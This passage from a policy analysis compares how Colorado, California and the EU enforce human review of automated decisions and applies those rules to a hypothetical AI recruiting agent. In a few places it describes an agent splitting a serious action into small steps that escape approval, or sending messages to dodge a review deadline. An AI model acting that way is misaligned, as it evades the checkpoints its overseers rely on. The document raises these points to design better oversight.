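- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output;
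- her written justification.

The items on evidence and on system information cover only what the reviewer could have consulted. A landlord could put the court file in a folder and truthfully list it as available, even if the manager never opened it. In a comment on the rules that Contestability summarises, Kerry Thornhill asks for records of what reviewers actually considered. This would be a useful change, and a log of opened files would be an easy way to supply part of the record.

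The written justification is the item most likely to expose a careless review, because a manager who has not read the court file will struggle to say anything specific about it. But she could now ask a chatbot to write a convincing justification from the documents in the folder. The draft bans this, and although an investigator might not be able to detect it from the text, he or she could compare the justification with the timestamps. If a manager took 42 seconds to read three documents and write four detailed paragraphs, she probably did not do the work herself.

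The draft's list also omits the reviewer's workload. An investigator can reconstruct it from the timestamps, but only with the records of every case the reviewer handled that day, not just one tenant's file.

### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the court order in the xAI case currently prevents him from doing so. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If an employer refused to review the rejections of 77 job applicants and a court counted each refusal as a separate violation, the employer could owe up to $1.54 million.

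#### The period for fixing violations

Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a notice if he thinks the company can cure the violation. The company then has 60 days to do so. He does not have to offer this period if he can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

It is unclear how a company would cure a sham review. It could properly reconsider the case of the tenant who complained, but that would not help other tenants whose requests it had approved or refused without reading. The attorney general could insist that the company review those cases again, but only after learning about them.

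Companies that routinely conduct sham reviews may not be entitled to the 60-day cure period, since they violate the Act repeatedly and probably know it. Crenshaw asked the department to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. Even under that reading, a company that confirmed a whole queue of refusals without opening the files could lose the cure period. The reading would mainly protect companies that made isolated errors, such as a reviewer missing a document in two unrelated cases.

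The requirement to offer a cure period ends on 1 January 2030. From then on, the attorney general can sue without giving notice. The same subsection requires him to report each January, beginning in 2028, on how many actions he filed and completed, how many cure periods he offered and how many companies failed to meet them. This duty ends on the same date, so unless the legislature extends it, the public will get reports only in January 2028 and January 2029. The reports need not cover the quality of companies' reviews.

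#### Money and staff

The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027. It assumed the department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days of work a week. The Act won't apply until halfway through that fiscal year, and the department has already had to write the rules.

This post would provide about 830 hours a year, enough for eight investigations of 100 hours each. The department's capacity is probably greater because it has other consumer protection staff, but it could not run planted test cases or blind second reviews at more than a few companies. It will depend heavily on complaints and deployers' own records.

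#### What a tenant can do without the attorney general

Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so a tenant who thinks her review was a sham cannot use the Act to demand the reviewer's timestamps in court. She can complain to the attorney general but cannot force him to act.

She keeps any rights she has under other laws. If she believes the landlord discriminated against her, she can sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and the records of the review may become evidence. The court would divide fault between the landlord and the screening company according to their part in the violation. The ADMT Act also generally voids contract terms that would make one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination. She may also have a claim against the screening company for the wrong eviction record under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to ensure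 that reports are accurate. Neither claim would depend on whether the property manager's review was meaningful, although a careless review could make the landlord look worse in court.

### Enforcement in California and the EU

The California Privacy Protection Agency, a specialised regulator, can audit businesses and fine them itself, and the state's attorney general can also take companies to court. The law that created the agency guaranteed it about $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. This money has to cover all of the state's privacy law, so it is not directly comparable with Colorado's appropriation for a single act. However, the agency has permanent staff who can learn how to examine a review.

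The agency's main difficulty is finding cases, because people who get no notice about automated decisions seldom complain. Audits could make up for this if the agency asks businesses that claim to fall outside the rules to show how their reviewers work. California does not presume, as Colorado does, that an output influenced the decision, so businesses have less reason to prepare this evidence in advance.

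| | Colorado ADMT Act | California ADMT rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney general | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments | €15 million or 3% of global turnover for most companies |
| Time to fix a violation | 60 days until 2030, with exceptions | No guaranteed period | Authorities can set a deadline for corrective action |
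| Individual lawsuits | None under the Act | None for breaches of these rules | None under the Act, but possible under the GDPR |
| Minimum period for keeping records | Three years after the decision | Two years for records of consumer requests | Six months for a deployer's logs |

The EU has the largest fines but one of the shortest periods for keeping evidence. An employer could lawfully delete its system's logs after six months if no other law required it to keep them. An authority that began investigating a year after a rejection might find the applicant's file but no record of when the recruiter saw the ranking or whether she changed it. Colorado's three-year retention period would cover that delay.

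The AI Act is also less specific than Colorado's August draft about identifying the people involved. It requires systems to log who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. Logs for hiring or credit scoring must help people trace and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not expressly require those logs to identify the recruiter or credit officer. A deployer that wants to be able to prove human oversight should record their names.

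European authorities have a power that the Colorado Act does not mention. If documents are not enough to establish whether a high-risk system has led to a breach of fundamental rights, a public body that protects those rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system. The test could include cases where the output is known to be wrong, although the provision does not mention testing how well the human overseers perform. The EU AI Act also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and expert staff, but it does not set an amount, so the number of people available to test oversight will vary by country.

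### Cases about nominal review

Regulators cannot yet punish a sham review under the Colorado Act, California's ADMT rules or the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because none of these applies before January 2027. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar conduct under older laws.

In the United States, patients sued Cigna over its bulk denials of claims. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Employees acting on these matches followed people around shops, searched them or asked them to leave. The commission alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or properly trained its employees. The company agreed not to use facial recognition for security purposes for five years.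 Because the commission treated the company's failure to prevent foreseeable harm as an unfair practice, it did not need a statutory definition of human review.

The Uber case in Amsterdam is the closest precedent for a dispute over whether a review was real. Uber lost on that point for lack of evidence about its employees' role, and the court did not have to establish what they had been thinking. Colorado's attorney general could take a similar approach once he can enforce the Act, since a deployer that cannot produce records of its reviews may already have broken the duty to keep them.

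## Applying the review rules to AI agents

Records of a review help an investigator only if she knows which decision to ask about. With a scoring tool she does, because the tool gives the tenant in Denver one score and the landlord acts on it. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal through many steps, using other software, with little or no human approval of each step. It can change its plan partway through and hand some of the work to other agents, called sub-agents, so there may be no single step that decided the result.

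Suppose a company in Denver needs ten warehouse supervisors and gives the search to an AI recruiting agent. Of the agent's 2,000 candidates, 300 applied on the company's website and 1,700 have profiles it found on a professional network. It writes to 160 of them, 60 applicants and 100 people from the network. It fills the recruiter's 40 interview slots with the first people to reply, then stops. The agent never rejects anyone, but the 1,840 people it did not write to, including 240 applicants, hear nothing.

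One of those 240 applicants has run night shifts at a warehouse for nine years, but her job title is "shift lead". The agent first searched for "supervisor", which ranked her about 700th. A sub-agent then shortened her application to "warehouse worker, nine years". The agent had planned to read every application in full but dropped that step when its first messages got plenty of replies. On Monday the recruiter opens a calendar with forty interviews and sees nothing wrong.

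Any of these steps might have been harmless on its own. A better summary could have moved her up the list, and the agent might have reached her application if fewer replies had come in that week. The agent never had a rejection to show the recruiter for approval.

### Colorado's right to review

The Colorado ADMT Act can cover an AI agent's work even without an approval point, because the Act defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person that relates to matters such as selection for a job. An agent writing to one applicant and passing over another fits the word "action" well.

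The company would have a weak argument if it answered that it took no action about the shift lead. It could point out that the Act defines an adverse outcome as "a decision" that denies or restricts an opportunity, without repeating "determination, or action". But the right to review arises when an adverse outcome results from a consequential decision, a term that includes actions. The agent also took action affecting her when it ranked her 700th and stopped contacting people.

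The company has a stronger argument under the exclusions. The exclusion for routine work such as scheduling and routing doesn't cover the agent, even though it does much of that work, because it chose the people it scheduled. But a separate exclusion for "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation" does not depend on whether the activity influences who is selected. The company could argue that its agent searched a network and marketed a job to the people it found.

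That argument is serious for the 1,600 people from the network whom the agent never contacted, but much weaker for the 240 applicants, who had already found the job themselves. Most ranking tools begin with a search, so a broad reading would exclude software that the Act is plainly meant to cover, since it lists "ranking" as a form of material influence.

#### Whether the agent influenced the outcome

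The shift lead may not be able to rely on the presumption of material influence. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, applies the presumption to an output "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", and nobody at the company looked at the ranking. The version in the August notice also covered outputs that screened what the decision-maker saw, which would suit an agent better. It would be odd if a company could escape the presumption by checking less. Even without the presumption, the statute's own test is easy to meet here, since the ranking and the forty-slot limit determined who got an interview.

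In July, CCIA (2026) sent the attorney general several proposed tests for material influence. One test is whether the output narrows the options a person sees or merely organises information. The recruiting agent narrows 2,000 people to forty, so it would be covered even under this industry proposal. Another is whether the outcome would stay the same in "the substantial majority of cases" if the output were removed. This test works badly for agents that pass over most people. If the company had picked 160 names at random, about 85% of the 2,000 candidates would have had the same outcome, because most would have heard nothing either way.

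Small changes can also add up in a job that someone already has. Suppose a scheduling agent cuts a worker's week by another half hour every week for ten weeks. Each change looks like routine scheduling, but together they cut her week from 40 hours to 35 and her pay by an eighth. CCIA asked whether each schedule or payroll cycle is a separate decision with its own deadline, and suggested that one annual or periodic notice might be enough. A periodic notice would suit this worker better than ten separate ones if it compared her current hours with her hours at the start of the period.

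#### Finding out about the outcome

The shift lead can request a review only if she knows there was a decision to review. Colorado requires one notice before the deployer uses the software and another after an adverse outcome. The company can give the first notice by posting it where people interact with the business, such as its careers page. The 240 applicants could see it there, but the people from the network never visited the page, and most don't know the company exists.

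The Act may still cover them. Its definition of a consumer includes any individual whose opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates in a consequential decision, so a prospect in Ohio could qualify. CCIA objects that employers hiring in several states cannot easily tell whom this includes. A company using an agent can also argue that it evaluated only the people whose profiles the agent read, so the people who got the least attention may have the weakest claim.

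The second notice is due within thirty days after the company makes the decision, but it is hard to say when that happens. Suppose the agent ranked the candidates on 2 March 2027 and booked the last interview on 9 March, and the company closed the vacancy on 30 April. If the ranking was the decision, the notice is due on 1 April, when the company might still return to the list. If closing the vacancy was the decision, the notice is due on 30 May. Under that second reading, a company that recruits supervisors all year would never owe the notice if it never closed the vacancy.

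CCIA raised the same problem, using the example of a score produced on day 1 and an employment decision made on day 30. It argued that the duty should begin only when a decision has a recognisable impact on the person, because appeals against every intermediate step would be unworkable. That is sensible for a process that ends in a decision, but the recruiting agent's process stops without one, so the rule would need a date on which the lack of a response counts as an impact.

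### California's analysis of an output

Under California's rules, human involvement requires a person to analyse the output, along with other relevant information, before the business uses it to make a decision. The recruiter looked at a calendar of forty interviewees. Even if she studied all of them, she analysed nothing about the 1,840 people missing from the calendar, so she was not involved in the decisions about them.

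It is also unclear what counts as the agent's output. A scoring tool produces one output per person, but the agent produced a ranking, thousands of summaries, 160 messages and a calendar, and the company could choose whichever is easiest for its recruiter to analyse. If she has to be involved in every outcome, the agent must stop and show her the full ranking with the applications and profiles. Reviewing 2,000 candidates at five minutes each would take her 167 hours, or about four working weeks, which would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

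The company has a better argument about scope. Zweifel-Keegan points out that California's rules cover only the "provision or denial" of something in a listed area, whereas Colorado's also cover access, eligibility and selection. An applicant who never gets an answer can reasonably say that the company denied her the job, but someone who never applied would struggle to say so. California's rules therefore probably protect the shift lead but not most of the 1,600 people from the network.

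If the rules apply, the company must explain beforehand which categories of personal information affect the output, what part a person plays and how it makes decisions about people who opt out. An agent that can choose its own sources can easily make this notice inaccurate. For example, the company may have told applicants that it would use their work history, and the agent may then look up their social media accounts. To keep the notice accurate, the company has to restrict the agent to the sources in the notice or stop the agent before it opens any other source.

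The exception for tools that solely assess applicants' ability to do the job also fits agents poorly. An agent that favours people who reply quickly, or stops when the calendar is full, does more than assess ability. The company would have to separate the assessment from the rest of the agent's work to have a good claim to the exception.

### Article 14 and continuous supervision

The EU AI Act suits how agents work better, because Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a system and stop it while it runs. A recruiter in Lyon could watch how many messages the agent sends, which sources it opens and which groups of candidates it passes over, and could notice that nobody with the title "shift lead" has received a message. The Act also avoids Colorado's difficulty with searching and marketing, because its list of high-risk uses expressly includes placing targeted job ads as well as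 filtering applications.

A stop control does little for an overlooked applicant, however. Halting the agent prevents more messages but leaves the shift lead in 700th place. The control is most useful against harmful actions, such as sending the wrong salary to a hundred people, and only if the recruiter acts in time. To correct an omission like this one, she also needs to be able to restart the agent with a different search and add people to the list by hand.

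The applicant herself would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. She could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the ranking was already an automated decision, because every later step drew strongly on it. The company would probably reply that SCHUFA concerned a refused loan and that nobody refused her anything. The ruling does not settle whether silence is enough for Article 22 to apply.

#### General-purpose agents

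Many companies will use a general office agent for hiring instead of buying one made for recruitment. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A company in Lyon that used its office agent for hiring could therefore have to build the monitoring and stop controls itself.

Colorado's law leaves a gap in the same situation. A company that adapts an agent only for its own use is not a developer under the Act, and its supplier has to provide documentation only for uses that the supplier marketed, configured, sold or licensed the software for. The company would have to give the shift lead a review, but the supplier might not have to give the company instructions for that review or a list of limitations. A company that cannot get this information by contract should not let the agent handle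 applications.

### What a reviewer can reconstruct

When a person receives a notice and asks for a review under Colorado law, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output and must consider primary evidence. The notice must also offer the person a way to learn the software's name and, where applicable, its version. These terms were written for a tool that takes in data and produces a result.

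#### Principal factors

A credit score depends on factors such as missed payments and the length of a credit history. The main reasons the shift lead got no interview were a search term, a poor summary and a full calendar. Only the first two relate to her, and the agent may not have recorded any of the three as a reason.

The reviewer is safer relying on the log the agent made as it worked than asking the agent why it passed over the candidate. The agent's answer would be fluent, but it would be newly written text and might not match what happened. Asking could also break Colorado's ban on using AI to assist in a review.

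Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer violates the notice requirement if it cannot explain how the software materially influenced the decision or cannot accurately give the principal reasons. If the adopted rules keep this, a company could not use its agent's complexity as an excuse. It would have to choose an agent whose steps it can explain or keep the agent out of decisions that can go against people.

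If an adverse outcome results from incomplete information, the same draft requires the company to disclose this in the notice and state what else it would need. The company could tell the shift lead that the agent had no description of her supervisory work, and she could then send one with her request for review. But the company would have to know that the summary had left that work out.

#### Version

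An agent has no single version because its model, written instructions, tools, sub-agents and any memory of earlier work can each change separately. The supplier might update the model on 5 March, between the ranking and the last interview, while the recruiter changes the instructions every few days. The product's version number would not reflect her changes.

The statute requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings. Developers can use public release notes if they also alert each deployer directly. The company has to record its own changes. The simplest way is to save the complete setup with every run, so that a reviewer in June can see which model and instructions the agent used in March.

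Sub-agents from other companies make this harder. Under the August draft, a "midstream developer" (a company that builds someone else's covered software into its own product) must reasonably obtain the documentation for that component and pass it on to its customers. The draft's example is an application built on another company's language model. Under the statute, however, a component's maker is not a developer if it has no actual knowledge that the component is being used in covered software. If the recruiting agent chooses an outside summarising service on its own, the service's maker may therefore not have to explain to anyone why the summary described a shift lead as a warehouse worker.

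#### Primary evidence and sources

The primary evidence about the shift lead is her application, not the agent's summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary will repeat the mistake. For someone from the network, the primary evidence is a profile that may have changed since March, so the agent has to save a copy of what it read.

The October draft required deployers to name the sources of personal data, including data brokers, schools and employers, and presumed that they knew their vendors' sources. Crenshaw called this infeasible and asked for categories of sources instead. His objection is weak for the agent's own searches, because software can record every page it opens more easily than a company can trace how a data broker compiled a file. It is stronger when a sub-agent buys a profile from a broker, which may have bought it from someone else.

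#### Finding one person in the log

A complete log may still be of little use to the reviewer. If the agent takes fifteen steps for each of 2,000 candidates, the log has 30,000 entries. The reviewer can search for the shift lead's name and find perhaps a dozen, but she will miss the agent's search for "supervisor" and the forty bookings for other people that filled the calendar. Those entries explain the shift lead's outcome but don't contain her name.

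Better displays may not solve this, since the new design tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* barely changed people's accuracy. A company can do more by having the software record each candidate's final status and the step that set it. For example, "Application not read; interviews full on 9 March" would give the reviewer most of what she needs.

CCIA asked for a rule that a reviewer need not replicate the whole analysis, and this is clearly right for agents. A reviewer can read the shift lead's application in ten minutes and judge whether it deserved an interview. The agent's log matters more for writing an accurate notice and finding other applicants the agent missed.

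The reviewer also needs to be able to offer a slot. If all forty are full and she cannot add another, her review could not change the outcome, however carefully she reads. A company that uses an agent should therefore keep a few slots free until the deadline for requesting reviews has passed.

### How people supervise agents at work

Most of the published figures on supervision come from programming, where agents came into wide use early. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, wrote in March 2026 that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Like an override rate, this figure does not show whether users reviewed the requests carefully, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who has approved nearly every request has little reason to read the next one carefully.

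Many users stop approving individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

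This is close to the supervision that Article 14 describes, and it may be a reasonable way to work with code. A programmer can test the program and can usually restore the previous version. The recruiter has neither advantage. Nothing breaks when the agent overlooks the shift lead, so nothing prompts the recruiter to interrupt. The figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly people tire of approving steps than of whether watching an agent would protect applicants.

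Employers may not have assigned anyone to supervise their AI agents. Staney cites a survey of almost 5,000 workers by the company JobAssist. Among those who use several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing those systems had become a meaningful part of their work, but only 24% said that it appeared in their job description or performance goals. If an employer hasn't formally given anyone this work, it would find it difficult to show that it had assigned oversight to trained people with enough support, as Article 26 requires.

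Suppliers' default settings can make the problem worse. Staney also reports that OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for business customers in December 2026, describing them as assistants that can take on continuing responsibilities. A recruiter could start using one for job applications before her employer has decided whether to allow it. Companies should check which agents their existing software already includes, since the duty to offer a review applies even if no one meant to buy a hiring tool.

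### Four arrangements for reviewing an agent

#### Approval before serious actions

The company could let the agent search and draft freely but require a person's approval before any action with serious or irreversible effects. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends such checkpoints in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026). If the recruiter spends a minute on each of the 160 messages, approving them all takes two hours and forty minutes.

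For the shift lead, this would misdirect the recruiter's time. She would check the messages to people the agent had chosen but never see the 1,840 others. The company can fix this by requiring her approval before the agent ends the search. The agent would first have to show her whom it had left out and why. She could easily approve such a long list without reading it, so the list should put applicants first and group them by reason. A group of 200 headed "application not read" would be hard to approve without thinking.

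Agents can also divide a serious action into small ones that need no approval. Lowering a candidate's rank once is trivial, but lowering it five times may keep her from getting an interview. The company should set its checkpoints by the combined effect of the steps on the person.

#### Limits on the agent's authority

Another option is to restrict what the agent may do without a person. A useful model is the health insurance rule that software may approve treatment but a clinician must handle denials. The recruiting agent could invite applicants to interviews on its own, while a recruiter read the applications of everyone it did not invite. Reading 240 applications at five minutes each would take twenty hours. That is a lot of recruiter time, but a person would read the shift lead's application before the jobs were filled.

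In California, the recruiter's reading of the applications could count as human involvement if she also analysed the ranking and met the rest of the test. In Colorado, her independent work might rebut the presumption of material influence. Neither argument would apply to the people from the network, because she did not read their profiles.

Instructions alone are not enough to limit what an agent uses. An agent told to use only the application may still open a social media page if it has web access, so the company should remove that access from the agent and every sub-agent. People can also undermine the review by scheduling it too late. If the agent fills all forty slots before the recruiter starts reading the 240 applications, her review can't affect who gets a slot.

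#### Sampling completed runs

After the agent finishes, a recruiter could judge a random sample of 100 of the 1,840 people it left out, without seeing the ranking. At five minutes each, this would take a little over eight hours. If she finds six who deserved an interview, the best estimate for the whole group is about 110, but with a sample this small the true number could be from about 50 to 230.

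Only this one of the four arrangements measures how many good candidates the agent misses. It also fits the August draft, under which developers should give deployers instructions for collecting and analysing aggregate data where appropriate. If the sample showed that the search term was the problem, the company could run the search again for everyone.

Sampling helps almost nobody in the current round unless the company reruns the search. The shift lead has about a one in eighteen chance of being in the sample. A sample of 100 is also too small to reveal most differences between groups, so a company worried about discrimination has to examine the outcomes of all 2,000 candidates.

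CCIA argued in July that high-volume processes may need "proportional review mechanisms" instead of individual review of every decision. Sampling is a good general way to review an agent's work, but it should not replace a review that a person requests, because the statute gives each consumer the right to one and few people are likely to ask.

#### Treating silence as a decision

The company, or a regulator, could set a date after which anyone who has heard nothing counts as not selected. The notice would then go out, and the right to request a review would begin. EU law already has a similar rule for document requests. When an EU institution fails to answer a repeated request within the time limit, its silence counts as a refusal that the person can challenge in court.

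If 5% of the 240 applicants asked for a review, a recruiter would spend only two hours on the twelve cases. The notices need accurate reasons, which the company can take from the final status in the log. A company that has to tell applicants "we filled our interviews before anyone read your application" will also have a strong incentive to read more applications.

Notices to the other 1,600 people are harder to justify. Most never contacted the company and would be puzzled by a notice that it had decided not to contact them. CCIA's warning that too many notices would take up staff time needed for serious cases is persuasive. But if the Act covers these people, the company cannot exempt itself, so the attorney general should settle the question by rule.

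If any message could reset the deadline, the agent could evade it by writing to all 240 applicants the day before to say that the company was keeping their details on file. Only an interview, an offer or a clear refusal should therefore end the waiting period. The deadline also has to run from the date of each application, or a company with a permanently open vacancy would never reach it.

#### Combining them

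No arrangement satisfies all three laws by itself.

| Arrangement | Colorado ADMT Act | California ADMT rules | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before serious actions | Does not replace a review on request | Counts only for people whose information the approver analysed | Suitable, if the approver can refuse |
| Limits on authority | May rebut the presumption for applicants whom a person independently assessed | Counts for applicants whose ranking and file a person analysed | Suitable, especially if the provider builds them in |
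| Sampling completed runs | Finds faults but gives no individual review | Does not count for people outside the sample | Supports monitoring |
| Treating silence as a decision | Gives the notice and the review a starting date | Does not count as involvement, but gives any appeal a starting point | Not required |

The company in Denver would need about ten and a half hours of a recruiter's time, apart from the notices, to give applicants a deadline for requesting a review and check a sample of everyone else. Reading all 2,000 files would take 167 hours. The shorter option protects the shift lead only if she reads her notice and asks for a review, and the company has kept an interview slot for her. If the company can spare another twenty hours, having the recruiter read the 240 applications before the interview calendar fills would protect her better.
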